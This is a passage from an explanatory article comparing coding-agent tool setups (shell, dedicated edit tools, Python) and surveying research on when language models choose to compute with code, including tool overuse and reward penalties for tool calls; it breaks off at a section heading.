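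A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Of the two agents above, the one that solves both tasks half the time has a pass^5 of 0.004, and the one that always solves the first task has a pass^5 of 0.5.

With ten attempts, pass^9 is very strict. A task scores 1 if all ten attempts succeed, 0.1 if nine do, and zero otherwise.

### Simple tools made the agents more consistent

These are the results for the three sets of tools that matter most here:

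| Model | Measure | Shell only | Shell plus simple tools | Python only |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | pass^5 | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3Coder-30B | pass^9 | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| Kimi K2.5 | pass^5 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.265 |
| Kimi K2.5 | pass^9 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pass^5 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pass^9 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.252 |

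The simple tools were the only addition that improved consistency for all three models at every value of k tested. Xu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 4.7 times, which is the rise in Qwen3Coder-30B's pass^9 from 0.020 to 0.094. The ratio is large because the starting score was low. Over 65 tasks, the gain is equivalent to solving about five more tasks on all nine attempts, and the model still couldn't do that for about nine tasks in ten. By the same measure, Kimi K2.5 gained about one task and Sonnet 4.5 about two.

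The researchers then ran the two open-weight models 30 times per issue to see whether the gains would last. Kimi K2.5's gain in pass^9 was almost the same, at 0.016. Qwen3Coder-30B went from 0.027 to 0.087, which is still a clear improvement, though closer to 3 times than 5.

To test whether the result held beyond the original 65 issues, they also tried three other sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. Here, pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the simple tools raised pass^5 by 15.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 8.4 on adding features and 8.0 on debugging from an error trace. For Kimi K2.5, the gains were 4.4, 4.2 and zero.

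The most likely reason is that the tools prevent small mistakes. With only a shell, Qwen3Coder-30B made 3.11 errors per trajectory in its dealings with the files and commands around it. Sonnet 4.5 made 0.54, and Kimi K2.5 only 0.35. The simple tools changed the mix of Qwen3Coder-30B's errors a great deal:

| Type of error, per trajectory | Shell only | Shell plus simple tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| An edit that leaves the code broken, such as a syntax error | 1.64 | 0.19 |
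| A malformed command | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| A wrong target, such as a path that doesn't exist | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Errors about the target nearly doubled. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tools check their arguments more strictly, so they reject mistakes that a shell command might have accepted. If so, part of the increase is an improvement, because an agent can respond to an error message but not to a `sed` command that silently changes nothing.

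Qwen3Coder-30B's finished patches also varied much less between attempts, as would be expected if fewer of them contained accidental damage. The two stronger models already made few such errors, which fits their smaller gains. But the researchers didn't directly test whether fewer errors caused the greater consistency.

The string replacement tool in this study took simpler arguments than the edit tool in the Pi runs, where the small Qwen3-Coder model often got its edit calls wrong. A dedicated tool can reduce a weak model's editing mistakes, but only if the model can fill in the tool's arguments correctly.

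### Python saved steps but didn't make agents more reliable

With only Python, all three models took far fewer steps than with only a shell:

| Model | Steps, shell only | Steps, Python only | Tokens written, shell only | Tokens written, Python only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 77 | 46 | 15,535 | 12,854 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 | 13,087 | 11,288 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 | 27,168 | 18,082 |

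The paper's headline figures are 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% lower token use. In the table, only Qwen3Coder-30B comes close to that reduction in steps, with 40%. Kimi K2.5 took 28% fewer steps and Sonnet 4.5 took 31% fewer.

The agents got back about as much text from their actions with Python as with the shell. Kimi K2.5, for example, received 26,298 tokens of output per trajectory with Python and 23,670 with the shell. It read and ran roughly as much with Python in fewer, larger steps, so the harness sent the growing history to the model fewer times.

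Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a third less. With only a shell, it often rewrote the same file several times before testing it. In Python, it tended to edit the file and run the code in the same block, so it learned sooner whether the edit worked. Schmid's payment script had the same advantage because it put the edit and its checks in one command.

An agent with a shell can run the same Python, so the interface changed the models' habits more than their abilities. The Python blocks also covered searching, reading and testing, so the saving can't be attributed to scripted edits alone.

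All three models were less consistent with only Python than with the shell, as measured by pass^5, and Qwen3Coder-30B almost never solved an issue in all nine attempts. The agents may have read too little of the code, though the study doesn't link this to the drop in consistency. Xu and colleagues identified the files that mattered for each issue, counting a file only if it was read in at least three successful trajectories with each set of tools. Sonnet 4.5 read 57.8% of these files with the shell and 53.2% with Python. The other two models also read fewer with Python.

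Python didn't always save tokens either. On the debugging tasks, Qwen3Coder-30B took about seven fewer steps with Python but used 200,000 more input tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.5 took nine fewer steps but saved almost no tokens.

### Why dedicated tools cost stronger models more

A shell command can do several things at once. This one searches for a word, displays part of a file and runs a test:

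```bash
grep -rn "timeout" src/ ; sed -n '1,40p' src/client.py ; python -m pytest tests/test_client.py
```

With dedicated tools, the same work takes a search call, a view call and a shell call. These take three steps unless the agent makes several calls in one response, which is rare.

Xu and colleagues measured how much each model combined its work in this way. They split the shell commands into basic operations, such as reading, searching and editing, and divided the number of operations by the number of steps. The order of the models matches what happened when they got the simple tools:

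| Model | Operations per step, shell only | Steps, before and after adding simple tools | Input tokens, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 1.15 | 64 → 43 | 980,000 → 662,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | 56 → 59 | 950,000 → 1,141,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | 74 → 80 | 2,140,000 → 2,576,000 |

The shell-only averages here differ from those in the Python comparison (64 steps for Qwen3Coder-30B instead of 77), so the two tables can't be combined to compare Python with the simple tools.

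Sonnet 4.5 had averaged one and a half operations per step, and the tools split some of that work into separate steps. Qwen3Coder-30B rarely combined operations, so the tools split up little of its work, and it needed fewer steps to recover from broken edits. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but the explanation is sensible.

The extra steps explain only part of the extra input. Kimi K2.5 took 5% more steps but used 20% more input tokens, so its average input per step grew by about 14%. Part of that growth may come from the definitions of the four added tools, which the harness sends at every step. With discounts for cached input, cost would rise less than token use.

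The breakdown of operations also shows that, without an edit tool, every model except Qwen3Coder-30B wrote files more often than it edited them in place. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 18.1 file writes and 0.5 in-place edits per trajectory, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 8.2 and 0.5. Qwen3Coder-30B, the model that kept breaking the code, averaged 5.3 writes and 7.6 in-place edits. The writes include new test programs and saved editing scripts, so they weren't all rewrites of source files.

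### A full set of tools against bash alone

Fan and colleagues made a starker comparison, between a full set of eight tools and a version with only bash for working on the code. The full set included bash and separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. Both versions kept two auxiliary tools, for updating a plan and retrieving old output. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, all with a context window of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 300 steps. Each agent attempted each task once.

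| Benchmark and model | Solved, full tools | Solved, bash only | Cost per task, full tools | Cost per task, bash only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |
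| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mistral Medium 3.5 | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 | $2.75 |

Nemotron-3 30B did badly with bash alone because it kept calling tools that the researchers had removed. It had apparently learned to read and edit files through those tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and its average run shrank from 71 steps to 15. On SWE-bench Verified, 75.4% of its bash-only runs ended without an edit, compared with 27.8% when it had the full set of tools. Its cost per task was low mostly because it stopped early.

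This is some of the best evidence that training can tie a model to a particular interface. The model favored the dedicated tools and didn't use the shell instead, which is the reverse of what Cursor and Codex users complain about.

The largest Nemotron-3 model did better with bash on both benchmarks, and on SWE-bench Verified it did so at about half the cost and with 32% fewer tool calls. The median size of its largest edit there rose from 18 lines to 54, and it returned to already-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6.

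All four models went back to edited files less often with bash, but for different reasons. Nemotron-3 30B hardly edited anything. Its edits also got smaller, as did Mistral's, so the larger edits the 550B model made with a shell are not a general effect of having one.

### Why Mistral's result depended on the benchmark

Mistral Medium 3.5 solved a third fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks with bash alone than with a full set of tools, but it solved more Terminal-Bench tasks. Fan and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of work, since Terminal-Bench tasks suit the shell. Even when the model had every tool, it used bash for most of its actions on Terminal-Bench, while on SWE-bench Verified it relied much more on dedicated tools.

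The evidence for the first half of this reversal is stronger than for the second. With only bash, Mistral solved 116 fewer of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. It solved six more of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, but that difference isn't statistically significant, and the bash-only version cost more. It's safer to conclude that losing the dedicated tools hurt Mistral badly on SWE-bench Verified and didn't noticeably hurt it on Terminal-Bench.

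Mistral did worse on SWE-bench with bash alone mostly because more of its runs never reached an edit. With only bash, 32.8% of runs ended without editing any file, compared with 1.2% with the full set of tools. Among the runs that did make an edit, about 67% succeeded with bash, where Mistral had to script its edits, and 69% with the full set. Mistral may have reached the editing stage mainly on the easier issues, which would make the bash figure look better than it should. The share of unresolved runs that failed to find the right file also rose, from 16.0% with the full set to 41.4% with bash alone.

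It is less clear why Mistral stopped so early, but the prompt may have contributed. According to one part of the bash-only prompt, every interaction with the codebase went through bash, but the list of tool rules still described bash as being for "tests, lint, git status/diff". A model that took the list literally had no approved way to edit a file. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral did fine on Terminal-Bench with the same prompt. Nobody has tested whether the prompt contributed.

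### How much weight the two studies can bear

In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, removing the tools also removes the read checks and automatic diagnostics, and the instructions change too. The agent with the full set could read up to eight files at the same time, which the bash-only agent couldn't do with separate calls.

Their cost figures use one input price and one output price per model, with no discount for cached text. A good part of the 550B model's saving comes from sending the history fewer times, so the saving would probably be smaller at the discounted prices most providers now charge for cached text.

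The single runs are a bigger problem for the small differences than for the drops of 15 and 23 points, which ordinary variation can't explain. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in three harnesses on 445 SWE-bench tasks. In the first run, the harnesses were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In the second, one was 3.4 points behind another, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The 550B model's 3.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified was also statistically significant, but it would take a repeat run to confirm it.

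Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating every attempt, and they kept more of the setup the same, but this limited them to a small set of 65 issues. They also gave agents simple tools in addition to the shell, so their results show the effect of gaining an edit tool, while Fan and colleagues' results show the effect of losing one.

### Newer models in whole harnesses

Liu and Han come closest to repeating the comparison with current models. They ran seven models in the bash-only mini-SWE-agent and in two harnesses with edit tools, Claude Code and OpenCode. They also reran the same model in the same harness to see how much of any difference was due to chance.

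Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it solved 95.1% with Claude Code, 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% with OpenCode. Those differences weren't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Averaged over four models, the solve rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points.

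Small models don't necessarily need dedicated tools either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 71.5% and 70.3% of the larger set in two runs with only bash, and 69.7% in Claude Code. Nemotron-3 30B, which is a similar size, did far worse without its tools. A model's training probably matters more here than its size.

On the hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) ran four small models in five harnesses on 413 SWE-bench-Live issues. With its Qwen model, two of the harnesses solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Some of those differences may come from run-to-run variation rather than from the harnesses.

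Many of the issues that only one harness solves may be solved by luck, not because harnesses are good at different issues. Liu and Han looked at 12 cases where, in each of two runs, one harness solved a task and the other failed. The same harness succeeded both times in only 5 of them.

The costs depended on the model, and agents with only a shell didn't always take fewer steps. The instructions and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost nearly the same in every harness, at $0.42 per task in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the others.

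Other comparisons also find larger differences in cost than in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Each model's success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Liu and Han also cite an experiment by Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) that restricted agents to a tool for executing code. Success rates stayed level, while the effect on cost depended on the task and agent.

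### When the harness matters more than the tools

A comparison of whole harnesses can reflect differences unrelated to editing. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the tools the same and changed how the harness handled a long history. The standard version kept the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the agent kept repeating a failed command or stopped making progress.

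In a context window of 20,480 tokens, the modified version raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. In a window of 262,144 tokens, the model solved 102 tasks with one version and 101 with the other. Lewis ran each task once per version, but the gain in the small window is too large to attribute to chance, and three other models also improved.

So a shell-only harness could look worse than another just because it manages its history badly. This is a concern with mini-SWE-agent, which can't shorten the conversation. On the 45 hard tasks, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's runs in that harness ended because they overflowed the context window, though Liu and Han found that the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too. The problem doesn't affect the comparison by Fan and colleagues, who shortened the history the same way with both sets of tools.

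### Losing the edit tool and choosing not to use it

These experiments are good evidence that a strong model can fix bugs without an edit tool, but they show much less about whether it should use one when it has one. In a bash-only run, the agent has to make every edit through the shell, even when the shell doesn't suit the change. With the full set of tools it can choose, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues report how many edits the agents made by script, or whether those edits were better or worse than the direct ones.

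Liu and Han removed only the file-editing tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks. The result was within one task of the normal version, which had solved 36, 35 and 35. Removing the shell instead also changed the result by no more than one task. Opus 5 can apparently fix these bugs with either the shell or the editing tools. But with 45 tasks, the study would detect a difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of edit.

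Comparing scripted edits with edit calls in existing logs wouldn't show which work better, because agents tend to use scripts for bulk changes and after an edit call fails. Scripts would look worse if the failed calls were on difficult files, and better if the bulk changes were easy renames.

A fairer test would give the agent both tools and wait until it proposed a script. The harness would then, at random, either run the script or ask the agent to make the same change with the edit tool. The tasks would have to include large renames as well as ordinary bug fixes, because a typical bug fix changes only a few places, so a script can save little work.

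## Do models know when to hand a task to code?

A randomised test could show whether scripts or direct edits work better, but an agent has to choose before it sees the result of either. A model faces the same choice whenever it could either write out a result itself or write a program to compute it, as when it multiplies two numbers, counts words, sorts a list or renames a variable. Most experiments on this choice use questions with known answers. They show that models choose badly both by running programs for sums they can do unaided and by writing out results themselves when a few lines of Python would get them right.

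### How computation moved out of the model

In 2022, the usual way to have a language model solve a maths problem was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before answering. The model also did the arithmetic, often wrongly. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write its reasoning as a Python program instead, and a Python interpreter ran the program to produce the answer.

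They tested this mainly with Codex, an early OpenAI coding model that shares only its name with the current agent:

| Task | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K: school-level word problems | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard: the same problems with a larger number in each | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting objects of one kind in a list | 73.0% | 96.7% |

The program helped most when the numbers were large. Gao and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning on 25 problems with and without the large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the model usually still set up the problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

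The counting task splits the work between the model and code in the same way as a batch script. Given a list with a chair, two potatoes and a cauliflower, and asked for the number of vegetables, the model had to decide that the chair wasn't a vegetable. It wrote down each vegetable with its quantity, and Python added up the quantities.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, made the same change in the same month and gained about 12 percentage points on average over eight sets of questions. Their example is a calculation that repeats 50 times. If the model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it gets all 50 right less than 1% of the time. In a program, the model only has to write the addition once, inside a loop. The break-even model for file edits uses the same reasoning.

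Writing a program helps more when the model does worse without one. GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K with chain of thought, and programs raised that to 97.2%. On questions about financial reports, which involve larger numbers, programs raised its score from 58.2% to 74.0%.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to everything an agent does. Its method, CodeAct, makes each action a block of Python that can call tools, store their results and repeat calls in a loop. An agent that makes one tool call per step needs ten steps to look up ten prices, and the model has to copy each price into any later call that uses it. With CodeAct, the model can write one loop, and the computer makes the ten calls and passes the prices along.

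On 82 tasks that typically needed several tool calls, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded 74.4% of the time when it wrote its actions as code, 53.7% when it wrote them as formatted text, and 52.4% when it used JSON. It also took about two fewer turns per task with code. But on a separate test where each action was a single tool call, the same model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%), so the benefit of code for this model evidently came from combining calls. In the later tests of coding agents, working only in Python saved steps but made the agents less consistent.

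### What happens when the model chooses

With PAL there is no choice to make, because the model always writes a program. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, studied what models do when they can use either. They tried ten methods of prompting or equipping six models, on 14 tasks that code can solve. Some of their results for GPT-4o were:

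| Task | Text only | Code only | Free choice, with a Python tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Making 24 from a set of numbers | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Working out dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |

GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones. Its errors were on numbers in between, which it kept multiplying in text although they were too long for it. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 had the same Python tool and got every product right, because they switched to code as soon as the numbers were slightly large. A weaker model can therefore do better than a stronger one if the stronger one works in text on problems it needs code to solve.

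Telling GPT-4o to use code fixed its multiplication but made it worse at the other two tasks. The result for making 24 is surprising, because a short program can try every combination of the numbers. Instead, the model often guessed an equation and used Python only to check whether it came to 24. It delegated the arithmetic but did the search, which was the hard part, itself. Adding the standard instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, raised its score to 88%.

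So a record that a model "used code" doesn't show how much of the work the code did. This also applies to scripted edits, because a model delegates much less to a batch script than to a rule script.

Dates are different because the model has to interpret a description in ordinary language, and Chen and colleagues suggest that writing in code restricts its reasoning. A file edit that depends on what the surrounding code means could have the same problem.

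The researchers also had each model rate its confidence in solving a task by text and by code, then use the method it rated higher. This was not a reliable way to choose. To compare methods across tasks, the researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the best method's score on that task. GPT-4o scored 86.9 with this approach, up from 80.6 when given only the question. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 88.2 to 75.2, and the average over all six models fell from 72.8 to 69.4.

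Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, trained a small Llama model to make the choice for GPT-4o. The small model recommends text or code, reads GPT-4o's answer and can then recommend a different method or a better program. It also gets a report from a script that looks for loops, searches and similar features in the code, which helps it notice programs that only check a guess. These are the average scores on 37 tasks, on the same kind of scale:

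| Method | Score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o, question alone | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and then always code | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o, free choice with a Python tool | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o, one choice made by a trained Llama model | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 86.4 |
| o1, text only | 82.7 |

GPT-4o's own choices were hardly better than always writing code. Results improved considerably when a trained model made a single choice, and improved again when it could see the result and change course. However, CodeSteer used more tokens than the other GPT-4o methods, so some of its advantage may come from making more attempts. It had also trained on 28 of the 37 tasks, though with different questions. On the other nine, it still scored 81.3, compared with 72.1 for the single choice.

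### Needless programs and missing ones

Overuse means running a program or calling another tool when the model would have got the answer right without it. Underuse means producing by hand something the model should have computed. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measure overuse like this:

```text
overuse rate = α × β
```

Here α is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those on which it uses a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80% of questions without tools and calls a tool on half of those, its overuse rate is 40%. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B had an overuse rate of 66.2% and Mistral 7B had 30.3%.

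Qian and colleagues also gave two agent systems, both running GPT models, 50 GSM8K questions that they could answer without tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still called its file system 35 times, Python seven times and its user interface twice, and some of these calls redundantly saved its results. AgentGPT ran code 16 times, sometimes after it had already produced the answer.

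The overuse rate counts some calls that may have been worthwhile. A model that gets a question right once might get it wrong the next time, and a quick calculation in Python would protect against that. The rate also ignores underuse, so a model could get the best score, zero, by never calling a tool.

Later models still have trouble matching tool use to difficulty. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, had each model answer every GSM8K question eight times without tools. They called a question simple if the model got it right at least half the time and complex otherwise. Then they let the models decide whether to use tools:

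| Model | Calls per question, simple / complex | Accuracy on simple questions, without → with tools | Accuracy on complex questions, without → with tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 / 0.88 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 23.4% → 68.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro used tools almost as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used them more often on the simple ones. Gemini scored about 11 points lower with tools on questions it almost always answered correctly without them.

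Some of these changes would have appeared even if the tools did nothing. Zeng and colleagues sorted the questions by the models' scores without tools, so the complex group includes some questions on which a model was just unlucky. It would do better on those in any second round, which could explain part of GPT-5.2's small gain. Luck can hardly explain Gemini's loss, because it plays little part in a score of 98%.

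The same model can call tools when it doesn't need them and fail to call them when it does. Zeng and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each question 1,024 times without tools to estimate its ability. When tools were available, it averaged 2.2 calls on questions it had answered correctly more than 90% of the time, and often made none on questions it had answered correctly less than 20% of the time.

### What a model would need to know

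To choose well, a model needs some idea of what a tool would add. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured this by running each task once with the tool forbidden and once with it required. They scored each result from 0 to 1:

```text
utility = score with the tool - score without it
```

A model needs the tool when its unaided score is too low. This need limits the tool's utility, because a model that already scores 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. But a large need doesn't guarantee any gain. On GSM-Hard, a working calculator corrected 10 of Llama 3.2 3B's answers but turned 219 correct answers into wrong ones, because the model couldn't use it properly.

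The seven models often misjudged both quantities. Mistral Small 3.1 was asked to square numbers of up to 40 digits, and a calculator would have corrected 656 of its 1,000 answers. The model didn't use the calculator on 305 of those 656, and it did use it on 204 other problems where the calculator didn't improve the answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes used the calculator on problems it had said it could solve without help.

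When the tool is a program the model writes itself, the choice depends on at least four things.

GPT-4o misjudged its own error rate on medium-sized multiplications, but a model's internal state may contain the information it needs. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on tasks such as arithmetic, list manipulation and tracing what a program does. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations just before it replied, whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model would fail and one that it would solve, the classifier rated the first as more likely to fail 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

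The models' behaviour was much less discriminating. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Warning a model that tools were expensive reduced both useful and unnecessary calls. With Qwen3 4B, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task that the warning eliminated. Asking the models to think first about whether they needed a tool had mixed results. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it kept describing tool calls without making valid ones.

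Sun and colleagues then used the classifier to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, which said either that it needed a tool or that it could solve the task directly. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. Whether the models "know" their limits is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the classifier may partly be relying on features of the task, such as the length of the numbers, that happen to predict failure. Those features would still help in choosing when to use a tool.

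A model can tell the size of a multiplication problem from the number of digits, but before renaming `timeout`, it has to search the code to find out whether the name appears in 12 places or 1,200.

**How hard the task is to specify.** Python can sort a list of names with one short instruction. "Rename `timeout`, but only where it means the program's own setting" is also easy to say in English, but it is much harder to turn into a rule a program can apply. If the exceptions take longer to describe than the edits take to make, the model should make the edits directly.

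**Some programs take more work to check than others.** A program that sorts a list is easy to test on a few names, but one that changes code in 40 files may need a full test run and a careful reading of the changes, and the tests may not cover every change.

The last two are mostly questions of utility, which Wu and colleagues found much harder to predict than need. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of their six open-weight models. The classifiers for need usually beat the models' own judgement. With its need classifier, Gemma 3 27B used the calculator on 29% of GSM-Hard problems instead of 94% and scored slightly better. The classifiers for utility were unreliable. So a model may be able to tell that it will probably make a mistake by hand but still have little idea whether its program would do better.

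### Charging for tool calls in training

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, however the model reached it. Tool calls then carry no penalty, so training favours a call even if it makes a correct answer only slightly more likely. Zeng and colleagues found that tool use rose by up to 65% during this kind of training. When they also rewarded efficiency, tool use fell by 66.7% in a 7B model and 60.7% in a 32B model, with no loss of accuracy on maths problems.

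More tool use isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can also use tools too little. That was apparently the case in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026). Reinforcement learning raised the model's average from less than one tool call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy also improved on Countdown, a puzzle much like the 24 game.

The simplest remedy for overuse is to reduce the reward by a fixed penalty for each call, but the penalty is hard to set. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and using a program raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 95%. With a penalty of 0.1, the average reward is 0.85 with the program and 0.60 without it, so training favours the program. With a penalty of 0.5, the average reward with the program falls to 0.45, so training discourages it even though it raises accuracy by 35 percentage points. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong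 penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

Several 2026 methods try to charge only for calls that seem wasteful:

- *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a translation tool, applies the cost only after enough of the model's unaided attempts at the same problem have succeeded.
- *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives each task a free allowance. A task that needs four calls gets six, and the model pays only for calls beyond that.
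- *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and subtracts 0.5 for each one that wasn't.

Training on worked examples can also help, though unevenly. Qian and colleagues trained models on solutions that explain, at each step, whether a tool is necessary. On average, their models used tools 24% less and performed better. Llama 3.1 8B's overuse rate fell from 66.2% to 37.8% on GSM8K, but barely changed on the harder MATH problems, from 35.6% to 35.2%, although the training questions came from MATH.

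None of these reward schemes would transfer directly to file edits. The 12 changes in the `timeout` task take 12 calls to a string replacement tool but only one call for a script, so a fixed penalty per call would push the agent towards scripts whether or not they were the better choice. A judge like the one in *Spurious Tool Use* could instead discourage scripts, because it counts a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. A competent model can make 40 edits one at a time, so a strict judge would penalise a rule script even where it used fewer tokens and was safer. A fair penalty would have to reflect the tokens used and the damage done by wrong edits.

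### Do these results apply to file edits?

In the experiments on questions, the model either uses a tool or answers by itself, whereas an agent needs a tool to change a file at all. Overuse and underuse still have rough equivalents in file editing. Writing `fix_defaults.py` to change a few fields looks like overuse if the edit tool was working, while making 40 identical replacements one by one looks like underuse.

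Two tasks in the CodeSteer benchmark are fairly similar to file editing. When inserting text into a string, GPT-4o scored 8% if it reasoned in text and 100% if it reasoned and then wrote code. When deleting and modifying parts of a string, it scored 0% and 64%. In the text condition, however, Chen and colleagues had the model write out the altered string itself. With a direct edit, the computer already makes the replacement, so scripts should have a much smaller advantage over direct edits than code had over text in these tests.

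GPT-4o's trouble with medium-sized multiplications may apply better to file edits. An agent will probably make two edits directly and write a script for 2,000. It could choose worst at around 20 or 30, where direct editing still seems manageable but at least one edit is likely to go wrong. This is a guess by analogy, because none of these studies compared how often a model gets an edit wrong with its choice of method.

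The results on dates suggest a limit to scripting. When each edit needs a separate judgement, as in Schmid's payment example, a program can only apply decisions the model has already made.

The biggest difference is that a mistake in a file edit can carry over into the next attempt. A model that multiplies two numbers wrongly can try again from the same question, but after a script renames the wrong things, the next attempt starts from damaged files, which a corrected script may not repair. Much of CodeSteer's advantage came from trying again after a poor first answer. An agent could do the same with files only if it worked on a copy or restored the originals between attempts.

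The model can also hand over part of the job without risking the files, by running a program that searches them and prints what it finds. For the `timeout` task, this would print every line containing the name, including the `subprocess` call that should stay as it is. The model would then know how many places the name appears and could see which ones need an exception, instead of guessing both from the request. An unnecessary search wastes little more than an unnecessary calculation.

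## How does handing work to a program differ from handing it to a second model?

An agent can also pass a search or an edit to another language model, called a subagent. The harness starts a separate conversation with the subagent, sends it a request and returns its answer to the main agent. The subagent may be a cheaper model or a second copy of the main one. Either way, it starts with an empty history and works from what the harness gives it.

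A program needs exact instructions, while a subagent can fill gaps in a loose request, though it may fill them wrongly. An agent can also save a script as a tool and run it again later, so a mistake in the script can affect later work too.

| | Throwaway script | Saved tool | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent must specify | Every rule or replacement, in code | The same, plus arguments that suit later uses | The goal, in ordinary language |
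| Same input, same result? | Normally yes | Normally yes, until someone changes the tool | Not guaranteed |
| How errors show | A crash, or a wrong change wherever the rule matches | The same, again in every later use | Often a plausible edit that is wrong, or something left out |
| What a person can inspect | The code, if the log keeps it, and the changed files | The code, any tests for it and the changed files | The request, the reply and the changed files |

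### A program and a model on the same edits

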